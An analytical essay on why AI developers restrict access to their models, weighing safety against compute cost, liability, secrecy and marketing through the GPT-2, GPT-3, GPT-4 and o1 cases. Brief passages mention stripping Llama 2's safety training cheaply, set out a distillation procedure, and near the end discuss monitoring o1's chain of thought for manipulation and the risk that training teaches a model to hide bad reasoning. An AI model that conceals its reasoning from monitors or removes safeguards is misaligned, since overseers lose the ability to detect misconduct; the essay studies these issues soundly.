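# Why AI developers restricted access to their models: safety, compute cost, liability or product strategy

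## What the restrictions are and how a motive can be tested

A deployment restriction is any limit an AI developer sets on who may use a model, how much, with which tools, or in what form. Most companies that train large models set such limits and have often cited safety as the reason. Critics attribute the same limits to scarce computing power, legal exposure, secrecy and marketing. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about a TIME article, describes how leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models because skills that help a biologist or a network defender can also help an attacker. For instance, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small group in April 2026 so that defenders could harden their systems first, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune,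 though some analysts attributed the decision partly to marketing.

### Five kinds of restriction

A waitlist admits users in batches. Someone signs up for a new image generator, and the invitation arrives three weeks later.

A rate limit caps the number of requests a user may send, or the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) they may use, in a given period. For example, a chatbot user who reaches the limit in mid-afternoon may have to wait until evening to continue.

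A sandbox default is a setting that runs an AI agent in an isolated environment, with limited access to files or the network, unless someone changes it. AI agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, a coding agent asked to fetch a software library may be unable to reach the internet until the programmer permits it.

In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps, to more people or in larger versions. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. It first offered the model through a hosted service and planned to publish the model itself later, but the model leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

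The leaked file contained the model's weights, the numerical parameters it acquired in training. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run and alter the model. A developer with closed weights keeps them private, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. For example, the public can use ChatGPT in a browser but cannot download the model it runs on.

### Why the motive matters

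In the early debate about AI risk, many people expected developers to isolate any powerful system they built. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, recalls sceptics who said nobody would be foolish enough to give such a system much freedom, and that it would be kept behind physical and digital barriers and talk only to trained gatekeepers. Its writers, who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous, used to reply that a system with no effect on the world is safe but useless, and that people build AI because they want it to affect the world.

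Contrary to what the sceptics expected, developers connected models to the internet, let them run code and gave them access to customers' email and calendars, because an assistant that can do these things earns more. This account was written to argue a case, but anyone who has used a commercial coding agent can confirm this part of it.

The limits that remain are therefore exceptions to a policy of wide access, though developers may have set them for reasons other than caution. A message cap slows a would-be criminal whether the developer set it to prevent misuse or to save money, but the motive affects how long the cap lasts. If the developer set it because chips were short, it will go when more chips arrive, whether or not the model has become any safer. Anyone who relies on a restriction as a safeguard needs to know its purpose to predict when the developer will drop it.

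### Structured access and the release gradient

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the most developed account of restriction as a safety measure. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, inspect and change, and a tool that can write essays or sort photographs. A developer who publishes the file gives away both, while a developer who runs the model on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

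Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. It needs use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. Without the second set, the first offers little protection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that one research team undid the safety training of Meta's downloadable Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

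Shevlane argues that developers can't solve the problem by publishing only the harmless parts of a model, because any information sufficient for the good uses is also sufficient for the bad ones. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and so published it without the final piece of code that turns its calculations into text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could use the whole model, while those who didn't could get no text at all. A hosted service avoids this problem because the developer can monitor how people use the model, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out badly.

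Solaiman's release gradient is more of a map than an argument. From generative systems publicised between 2018 and 2022 she derived six levels of access:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, where people type into the developer's own website or app;
- access through the cloud or an application programming interface (API), a channel by which other companies' software can send requests to the model;
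- downloadable, where the weights are public but other components, such as the training data, may not be;
- fully open, with every component public.

At most of these levels, the developer also chooses whether to admit everyone or only a selected group. More open access makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control.

Solaiman's historical finding makes it hard to infer motive from the level of access. After 2019, closed and limited releases of language models became more common, and the more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Solaiman acknowledges that greater risk may call for greater care, but she also points to the number of large companies that could by then build such models and close them. Because power, risk and commercial value rose together, safety and business motives explain the trend about equally well.

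*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) later separated release from access, because a component may be public and still out of most people's reach. The paper puts the price of the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with public weights, at $200,000 or more, not including servers. That price excludes people who cannot pay it, without anyone at Meta having to decide to exclude them.

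Both accounts explain what a restriction can achieve, but neither is enough to establish why a given company imposed one. Toh and Jain observe that both the gradient and structured access describe choices developers make about their own products. A host that can monitor, throttle and revoke use can do so to stop a criminal, ration a busy server or shut out a competitor. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models only through a controlled service partly for commercial reasons, as well as out of worry about mass-produced disinformation. He also takes seriously the objection that developers with something to sell may not be the right people to decide who gets what access.

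### Five motives

Developers usually say they restrict access to prevent misuse, where someone uses the model to do harm, or accidents, where the model causes harm nobody intended.

A developer may also restrict access to save compute, meaning the chips, power and data-centre capacity needed to train a model and serve it to users. A company that hosts a model pays for every answer, and a chip that answers the public is not available for research. One researcher told Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries if a model could do their work. Saving compute can explain a rate limit or a waitlist, but it is a poor explanation of closed weights, since a developer that publishes its weights passes the cost of running them to whoever downloads them.

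A company may also restrict a model to avoid legal liability. Solaiman notes that it is unclear who is responsible for harm caused by an AI system, and that wide deployment makes some harm more likely. The law also varies from place to place. The European Union has the most comprehensive rules for the most capable models, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS.

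Restricting access can also protect a model from rivals. A competitor with the model's weights or training recipe could reproduce it, and even one with access only to its outputs can attempt distillation, which means training another model on those outputs to copy its abilities. Shevlane lists query quotas among the defences.

Product strategy covers a company's other commercial reasons: charging more for fuller access, gaining publicity by presenting a model as too powerful to sell, and creating lock-in, where customers build so much around one service that leaving becomes expensive.

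If one of these motives worked alone, it would leave a recognisable pattern.

| Motive | Where the limit should fall | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse or accidents | Dangerous tasks and unvetted users, whatever they pay | A better safeguard, or evidence of a smaller danger |
| Saving compute | Heavy users, long tasks, busy hours | New capacity or a cheaper model |
| Avoiding legal liability | Particular countries, age groups or kinds of content | A ruling, a settlement, a licence or a new law |
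| Protecting secrets from rivals | Weights, training details, outputs useful for copying | Rivals catching up, or a leak |
| Product strategy | Customers on cheaper plans | A launch date, a rival's release or a higher price |

A restriction seldom has only one motive. Solaiman describes rate limits as a way to prevent attacks and harmful output, and also to keep servers from being overloaded. Together with Shevlane's point about copying, this means that a single cap on queries serves three motives. A restriction is overdetermined when more than one motive would have been enough to produce it. The question "was it safety or was it money?" then has no single answer, because the limit would remain if either motive were removed.

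Interviews by Field and colleagues show that AI researchers readily combine motives for restricting access. In August and September 2025, they spoke to 25 researchers from frontier AI companies, universities and elsewhere about a hypothetical model that could automate AI research. Asked why a company might keep it for internal use, participants mentioned competitive advantage in 12 interviews, limited compute in 10, and security or the spread of capabilities in 6. One predicted that a company would withhold its largest model "not only because it's uneconomical but also because it risks distillation".

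In 10 interviews, however, participants said that companies would release the model because they need revenue and investors' money. These are forecasts by 25 of the 182 people invited, about a model that did not yet exist, so the counts are weak evidence of how often each motive has decided a real case. The researchers' security category included both distrust of other users and fear of copying, so it combined a safety motive with a commercial one.

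### Five tests

Patterns in the evidence can still shift the odds between motives. Five comparisons are useful, and every one of them can mislead.

The easiest test is timing, which means checking what changed just before the developer lifted the limit. A new data centre suggests compute, a new safeguard suggests safety, and a competitor's launch the week before suggests product strategy. But the industry moves fast enough that all three can happen in the same month. A competitor's launch is also consistent with a safety motive. Once a comparable model is on the market, withholding one's own protects the public less, so a developer that cared only about safety might reasonably release at the same time as one that cared only about sales.

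Checking a restriction's scope means finding out who is exempt, and above all whether they can buy the exemption. If a subscriber who pays ten times the price gets ten times the messages, the limit probably wasn't set because of danger. But charging for access can also serve safety. A company that has signed a contract is easier to trace than an anonymous free user, and Solaiman and colleagues observe that the cost of large volumes of output can itself discourage malicious users. Conversely, an exemption for "trusted partners" may look like a safety measure but actually go to the best customers.

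The equal-cost test is narrower but, where it applies, stronger. It compares two versions of a model that cost the same to serve but differ in access. Suppose a company sells one model to the public behind a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests and blocks or reroutes them, and gives the same model without the classifier only to vetted laboratories. The cost of serving an answer cannot explain the difference. Liability or pricing still could, because the test rules out one motive and leaves four. The test also depends on figures that outsiders rarely have. Solaiman and colleagues found no public information on what it cost to host GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and advertised prices are a weak guide to that cost.

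The fourth test is what the developer sacrifices by restricting access. It borrows from signalling theory in international relations, which addresses the problem that a state with aggressive plans will profess peace as warmly as a state without them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of credibility between states, starts from the difficulty of conveying private information when everyone knows the speaker has a reason to misrepresent it. The remedy is to do something that would require too great a sacrifice from an insincere speaker.

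In a 2023 brief that also covers the release of language models, CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to make good on them. It distinguished four mechanisms. A company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, for example for testing facilities. Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification, and reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered over time. Lost sales from a delayed model come closest to a sunk cost, because the company cannot get those months back.

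Let *c* be what a developer loses by restricting a model, *b* what it gains in reputation and publicity, and *h* the value it places on avoiding harm to others. A developer indifferent to harm restricts only if *b* > *c*, while one that cares restricts if *b* + *h* > *c*. The two behave differently only when *b* < *c* < *b* + *h*. A restriction that loses the developer more money or position than it gains in reputation and publicity is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than one that doesn't.

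Outsiders can sometimes estimate *c* from delayed revenue, but they can hardly ever estimate *b*, which may include a higher valuation or a friendlier regulator. The inequality also doesn't establish that *h* is a moral concern, because it still holds if *h* is replaced by expected damages in a lawsuit.

Restricting a model can also cost a company less than it appears to. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) discusses gazelles that leap high in front of a predator, a display that uses energy but relies on speed and agility they already need for escape. Similarly, a company that lacks the chips to serve a new model gives up few sales by withholding it, because it could not have met the demand.

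The last test compares private documents with public statements. Emails disclosed in a lawsuit, or a leaked memo, may give the same reason as the press release or a different one. A flat contradiction is about the strongest evidence of motive available. Agreement is weaker evidence, because staff who expect a court to read their messages write with that in mind. Litigants and leakers also choose which documents to make public, and they have their own purposes. *Beneficence Signaling* goes further and argues that nobody can detect intentions. A company's motive is hard to identify partly because many people are involved in a decision to restrict a model. An engineer's note about a chip shortage and a policy adviser's note about misuse may both be sincere, and both may concern the same cap.

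## GPT-2: the staged release of 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. When it announced the model, OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset. The next day, Howard (2019) pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that AI researchers usually shared their trained models.

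OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses that worried the researchers: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. They called the decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that they weren't sure it was right. They acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit who did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

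In its February post, OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, gives the full sequence of releases.

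| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | First edition of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

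(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Four universities and institutes studied the model as partners before its public release. The standard agreement gave partners the model free of charge for non-commercial research. They had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

### What OpenAI measured

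Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts, as a propagandist with a small staff might. Readers found the selections credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and around 75% for the two larger versions, a rate statistically similar to that of real Times articles. In August OpenAI cited one group of readers, 72% of whom judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

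A follow-up study used a script instead of a person to select the outputs. On a ten-point credibility scale, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. OpenAI wrote in November that the small gap between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest. That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because credibility rose more between the 355-million and 774-million versions. The last release looked safe partly because OpenAI had already taken the riskier step in August, when it released the 774-million version in a post that also described the credibility research as a reason for more caution.

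Detection went less well. OpenAI's first, simple detector identified text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. The November detector reached about 95%. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need 99.9% or better, because at lower accuracy most of the flagged text could be human-written. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a forum, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both the human and machine posts. It catches 95 of the 100 machine posts but also flags 495 posts by people, so more than four in five of the posts it flags are human-written. OpenAI acknowledged that 95% was too low for a detector to work alone, so the full release was not justified by a new technical safeguard.

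OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no code for doing so and no actual cases. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by retraining GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and obtaining propaganda consistent with each ideology.

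The lack of visible misuse on forums is limited evidence. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not observe skilled criminal groups or states well, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. For most of those months, the public also could not download anything as capable as the full model, so we can infer little from the lack of misuse about what an immediate release would have led to.

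### Replication

A staged release gains time only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first to threaten this. He announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his own copy on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that draws on interviews with the people involved, tells what happened next. Leahy had spent about 200 hours on the project, using computing that Google gave him for free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and described how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then took a different line. He thought the direct harm from GPT-2 would be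 small. What mattered was whether a laboratory could hold a model back without the rest of the field punishing it for doing so, because one day a model might be truly dangerous. That changed Leahy's mind. (His copy later turned out to be much weaker than the original anyway.)

In August two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their replica of GPT-2, arguing that many others could build one and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine text. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the pair had no experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Shevlane places the replica's performance between that of OpenAI's second-largest and largest versions. In September Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen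 Institute for AI released the largest version of Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something comparable. But the delay didn't affect everyone equally. A $50,000 bill deters a casual spammer but not a government, and governments were among the actors OpenAI was least able to watch. The price also fell over time. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in January 2026 trained a GPT-2-grade model in three hours for about $73.

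When OpenAI released the full model in November, it cited the minimal evidence of misuse, the small gain in the credibility of the model's text, the useful applications people had built and what it had learned from its partners. It noted that others had published larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a complete test case. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models did contribute to the decision, which is still compatible with a safety motive.

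### The charge of hype

According to Zeus News, Wired headlined its story "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and other outlets paraphrased it. OpenAI had put it more mildly, citing "concerns about malicious applications". But people remembered the headline, and many researchers suspected that OpenAI had wanted one like it. Howard reported that academic specialists in language processing mostly reacted badly, because they considered the model nothing special and saw no reason to withhold it except to attract the media.

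Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" and accused OpenAI of making research "more closed and inaccessible", according to The Lowdown Blog (2019). Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote in a post that The Next Web reproduced. Clark had already told early critics that part of the idea was to "have this conversation so we can figure out better approaches", including ways of assessing risk.

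GPT-2 used ordinary methods but wrote unusually well, so both the people who called it nothing special and those who disagreed had some evidence. Researchers compare language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. One critic joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the record on a standard set of Wikipedia articles by 0.8. That figure is correct (17.48 against 18.3), but on LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to follow a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 against a previous record of 99. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) describes its writer's shock at GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. He had once searched a chatbot's output for a single plausible sentence, and he disclosed that he was a former OpenAI intern.

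Shevlane offers a good explanation of why the argument became so bitter. Laboratories earn scientific credit for powerful new capabilities that also create risk, so a laboratory can hardly warn about its own model without seeming to boast. University researchers already felt that industry laboratories took too much credit.

Some critics had a more practical objection, which did not depend on whether OpenAI wanted publicity. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that "the biggest danger is not releasing it", because outsiders could not build defences against a model without studying it. He shared his own largest model with researchers who emailed him, after a quick search for their names.

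### Which motives survive

Saving compute cannot explain the delay, because users would have run the published weights themselves. OpenAI also had no product to protect, since it did not sell access to its language models until GPT-3.

Secrecy is also a weak explanation, because OpenAI had already released code that Leahy told Shevlane was "basically 80% of what you need" to build the model. The partner agreement limited OpenAI's liability and left the partners' unlimited. However, a laboratory that mainly feared lawsuits would also have had reason to withhold the smaller versions, which OpenAI released to anyone under a licence that merely asked for responsible use.

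Publicity and fundraising are harder to dismiss as motives. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, a month after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. A reputation for building dangerously powerful models probably helped. But the timing is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI would have benefited from the attention even if its fear was real. Gardner's complaint about journalists is stronger evidence, because a laboratory acting only out of caution would presumably have shown the model to experts first. However, OpenAI gave the partners the larger versions free, and its standard terms barred commercial use.

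Looking at what OpenAI lost by restricting GPT-2 doesn't help much either. OpenAI gave up no sales by waiting. It did lose goodwill among other researchers, and its staff seem to have expected this. "We weren't naive about how badly this would pan out", the senior employee said. But nobody can weigh that scorn against the publicity, so it isn't clear that OpenAI lost more than it gained.

The same employee told Shevlane that withholding the model mattered both because of possible misuse and as "a symbolic thing". He thought that if researchers did not start changing their publication habits while the stakes were low, they would not be ready when the stakes were high. OpenAI had said roughly this in public, but it had not mentioned Google, whose researchers wrote in January 2019 that a related system might generate realistic long articles. The employee recalled the reaction inside OpenAI: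 "We should try and frame this." OpenAI wanted to be first partly to set the terms of the debate, a motive that the usual list omits and that is not purely caution or marketing.

### Whether the fear was sincere, and whether it was correct

The evidence that OpenAI's safety concerns were sincere is fairly good. Staff were worrying about "deep fakes for text" during 2018, and some colleagues urged them not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. They shared samples internally and took care not to pick only the best ones, which suggests they wanted to find out how good the model was. These accounts are later recollections by people with a reputation to defend, but they date the worry to months before any press coverage. It is less clear how much of the worry concerned GPT-2 itself and how much concerned the models that would follow.

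OpenAI did worse at predicting misuse. Solaiman and colleagues conceded by November that the threat from less skilled actors was not as immediate as they had thought. The fake articles they had feared did not appear in large numbers in the forums they watched, even after the Brown and Salesforce models became available. Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, returned to the subject in a 2024 essay, which Willison (2024) quotes at length in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still believed that well-founded forecasts of AI risk eventually come true, but he thought that he and others had a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who used such forecasts to justify present policy.

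## GPT-3 to hidden reasoning: closed weights and competitive secrecy

By the end of 2019 anyone could download the whole of GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, and announced on 11 June 2020 that customers could use the model through an API. The service began as a private beta, free for two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the company had gone from withholding a text generator to selling one.

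### Three reasons for selling GPT-3

When it introduced its API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller businesses could use a hosted service. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily through an API, because it could change or end a customer's access but couldn't recall a published model.

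The cost of running the models explains why OpenAI offered a hosted service but, as with GPT-2, not why it withheld the weights. Protecting revenue and preventing misuse would each have been reason enough to withhold them from the start. If OpenAI had released the weights, another host could have undercut its price, and a spammer could have run the model unsupervised. OpenAI was fairly candid about its reasons, listing revenue first.

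OpenAI backed the misuse argument with controls that burdened its own customers. Every application had to pass a review before going live, in which OpenAI asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how its maker planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI worried most about products that would let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and it suggested remedies such as human review, filters and length limits. It also said it would cut off products that caused harassment, deception, radicalisation or spam. A company interested only in revenue had little reason to impose these controls. But tens of thousands of people had applied for access by September 2020, and if OpenAI couldn't serve them all anyway, a slow review lost it less business than it seemed to.

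That month OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its main investor, for use in Microsoft's own products. OpenAI (2020) assured API customers that nothing would change for them, while Microsoft (2020) announced that the licence was exclusive. Concern about misuse was compatible with licensing the model to Microsoft, a known company that could monitor its users, but it does not explain the exclusivity. Other large companies could have monitored their users too, and a developer worried only about misuse would have had no reason to promise Microsoft that it would turn those companies down.

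OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, after 17 months. OpenAI (2021) credited "progress with safeguards", including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and its review of applications. One would expect this of a safety restriction, with better safeguards replacing a cruder one. OpenAI also kept some limits where its safeguards weren't good enough. For instance, it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and it said it intended to allow some acceptable uses as its filters improved. The post is the company's own account, and OpenAI didn't say in it how much of the delay came from a shortage of servers.

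OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights closed when it ended the waitlist, which either safety or commercial motives would explain. Each new safeguard ran on OpenAI's servers, so it would have been easy to remove from a downloaded copy, and each new customer made the weights more valuable. In a later comment to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI described the choice as a continuation of the GPT-2 experiment. It said GPT-3 was much more capable than any earlier language model, so the company again had to decide how to release it.

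### GPT-4 and the admission about competition

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published its parameter count, 175 billion. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023, omits even the model's size, along with its architecture, hardware, training compute, training method and dataset construction. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" without saying which mattered more.

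The GPT-4 Technical Report showed how well OpenAI could forecast a model's performance without revealing how much computing GPT-4 had taken. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing. It plotted the forecast against the result in a graph, and the two matched closely. But it scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computing equalled 1, which hid the actual amount.

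In two interviews published the day after GPT-4's launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, ranked competition above safety as a reason for the company's secrecy. *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he told Fortune the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* (Vincent) quotes him telling The Verge that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

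Admissions like this are rare in the history of deployment restrictions, and this one deserves considerable weight because Sutskever had nothing to gain by playing down the more flattering motive and gave the same ranking to both outlets. His ranking also fits what OpenAI withheld. A fraudster who wants GPT-4 to write phishing emails doesn't need to know how many parameters it has. Only those with enough chips to train a similar model could use that number, which in 2023 meant large companies, well-funded start-ups and perhaps some governments. Keeping it secret certainly slowed Google and may also have slowed a reckless developer.

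Vincent also asked about liability. Developers scrape much of their training text from the web, including copyrighted work, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, so OpenAI kept it private for the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. His silence is weak evidence, since most lawyers would advise it whatever the facts. Copyright could explain secrecy about the data, but it has little to do with hardware or model size.

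Critics objected that the secrecy made the model less safe. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI argued that people can't work out where a model will fail unless they know what went into it, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's commercial right to keep its methods private but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever saw merit in the idea that wider study helps people develop safeguards, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason. That access let them test the model's behaviour but did not reveal what it was trained on.

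Others asked whether OpenAI's name still made sense. Fortune (2023) recalled that the company had promised in its 2015 founding statement to pursue its goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". When The Verge asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong."

### The email of January 2016

Sutskever had expected the change seven years earlier. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Elon Musk, then one of its backers, that publishing AI research could increase the danger, and sent him a blog post arguing the point. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages from the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and from OpenAI's own posts, includes Sutskever's full reply.

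In the reply Sutskever restated the blog post's argument that if AI could improve very suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would let someone unscrupulous with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. In a parenthesis he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered the message with "Yup."

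Other messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that this was more than one scientist's opinion. In November 2015 Altman planned a bylaw requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in a draft reply to a Wired fact-checker that OpenAI was giving away its research for now, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

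OpenAI had no product or revenue to protect in early 2016, so these messages are good evidence that its leaders took the safety argument for secrecy seriously before they had a commercial use for it. They also show that the early openness had a commercial side, since openly published papers helped OpenAI compete with Google for researchers, who like to publish.

OpenAI (2024) released the email in March 2024 to defend itself against Musk, who was suing the company for having abandoned its mission. The main text of the post quotes Sutskever's sentence about not sharing the science but cuts it off with an ellipsis just before the parenthesis about recruitment. The shortened quotation reads as a statement of principle, although the full sentence also involves hiring strategy.

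The email and the interviews indicate fairly clearly that competition was the main reason for the secrecy around GPT-4. In 2016 Sutskever predicted that OpenAI would close for safety reasons as its systems became powerful. When it did close in 2023, he said that safety was not yet the main reason. He may have been right both times about the danger to come, but by his own account competition led OpenAI to become secretive sooner.

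### How visible reasoning helps a rival

Reasoning models gave developers something else to hide, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, called its chain of thought. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. In its chain of thought, o1 writes out intermediate steps, tries different approaches and corrects its own mistakes. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

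A rival that can read the chain of thought can use it for distillation, roughly as follows:

1. It collects a large number of hard questions, preferably ones whose answers a program can check.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves both the reasoning and the answers.
3. It throws away the records that end in a wrong answer.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining text, one token at a time.
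5. Given a new question, its model now tends to write out similar steps before it answers.

A student model can learn much more from another model's reasoning than from its answers alone. For 17 × 24, the answer "408" teaches one fact, but the working "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408" can teach a method that also works for 23 × 31. If *x* is the question, *r* the reasoning and *y* the answer, training on answers alone raises *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the student writes the correct answer straight after the question. Training on the full record raises *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), the probability that it writes the steps and then the answer that follows from them. Each token of reasoning is a training target, so a solution with 2,000 tokens of working provides about 2,000 targets, while a bare number provides one or two.

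Copying a model's written solutions also spares a rival from having to find them by trial and error. Without examples to copy, a developer has to use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. This takes a lot of computing, and it barely works if the model almost never succeeds at the start. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, demonstrated the shortcut in January 2025, when it published its reasoning model R1 along with several smaller models trained on R1's written solutions.

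Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the final answer, and showed users a summary of the reasoning. A competitor can still collect the answers and summaries, but not the detailed steps or the corrected mistakes.

### Why OpenAI hid it

OpenAI says in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning when it decided to hide that reasoning from users. Most of its explanation concerns monitoring. If the chain of thought reflects how the model reaches its answer, staff can read it for signs that the model is, for example, trying to manipulate a user. This works only if the model can write freely, because training it to keep its reasoning polite and within policy might teach it to write harmless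 reasoning while still behaving badly. OpenAI therefore did not train the reasoning to meet those standards, and it did not want users to see text that might break its rules.

Monitoring requires that OpenAI not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, but it does not require secrecy, because the company could show users the reasoning without training the model to change it. The best reply is that every embarrassing passage users posted online would give OpenAI a reason to train such passages away, and after enough of this the reasoning would no longer reveal much. OpenAI did not spell this out, and it is only a plausible guess about how a company would behave under criticism.

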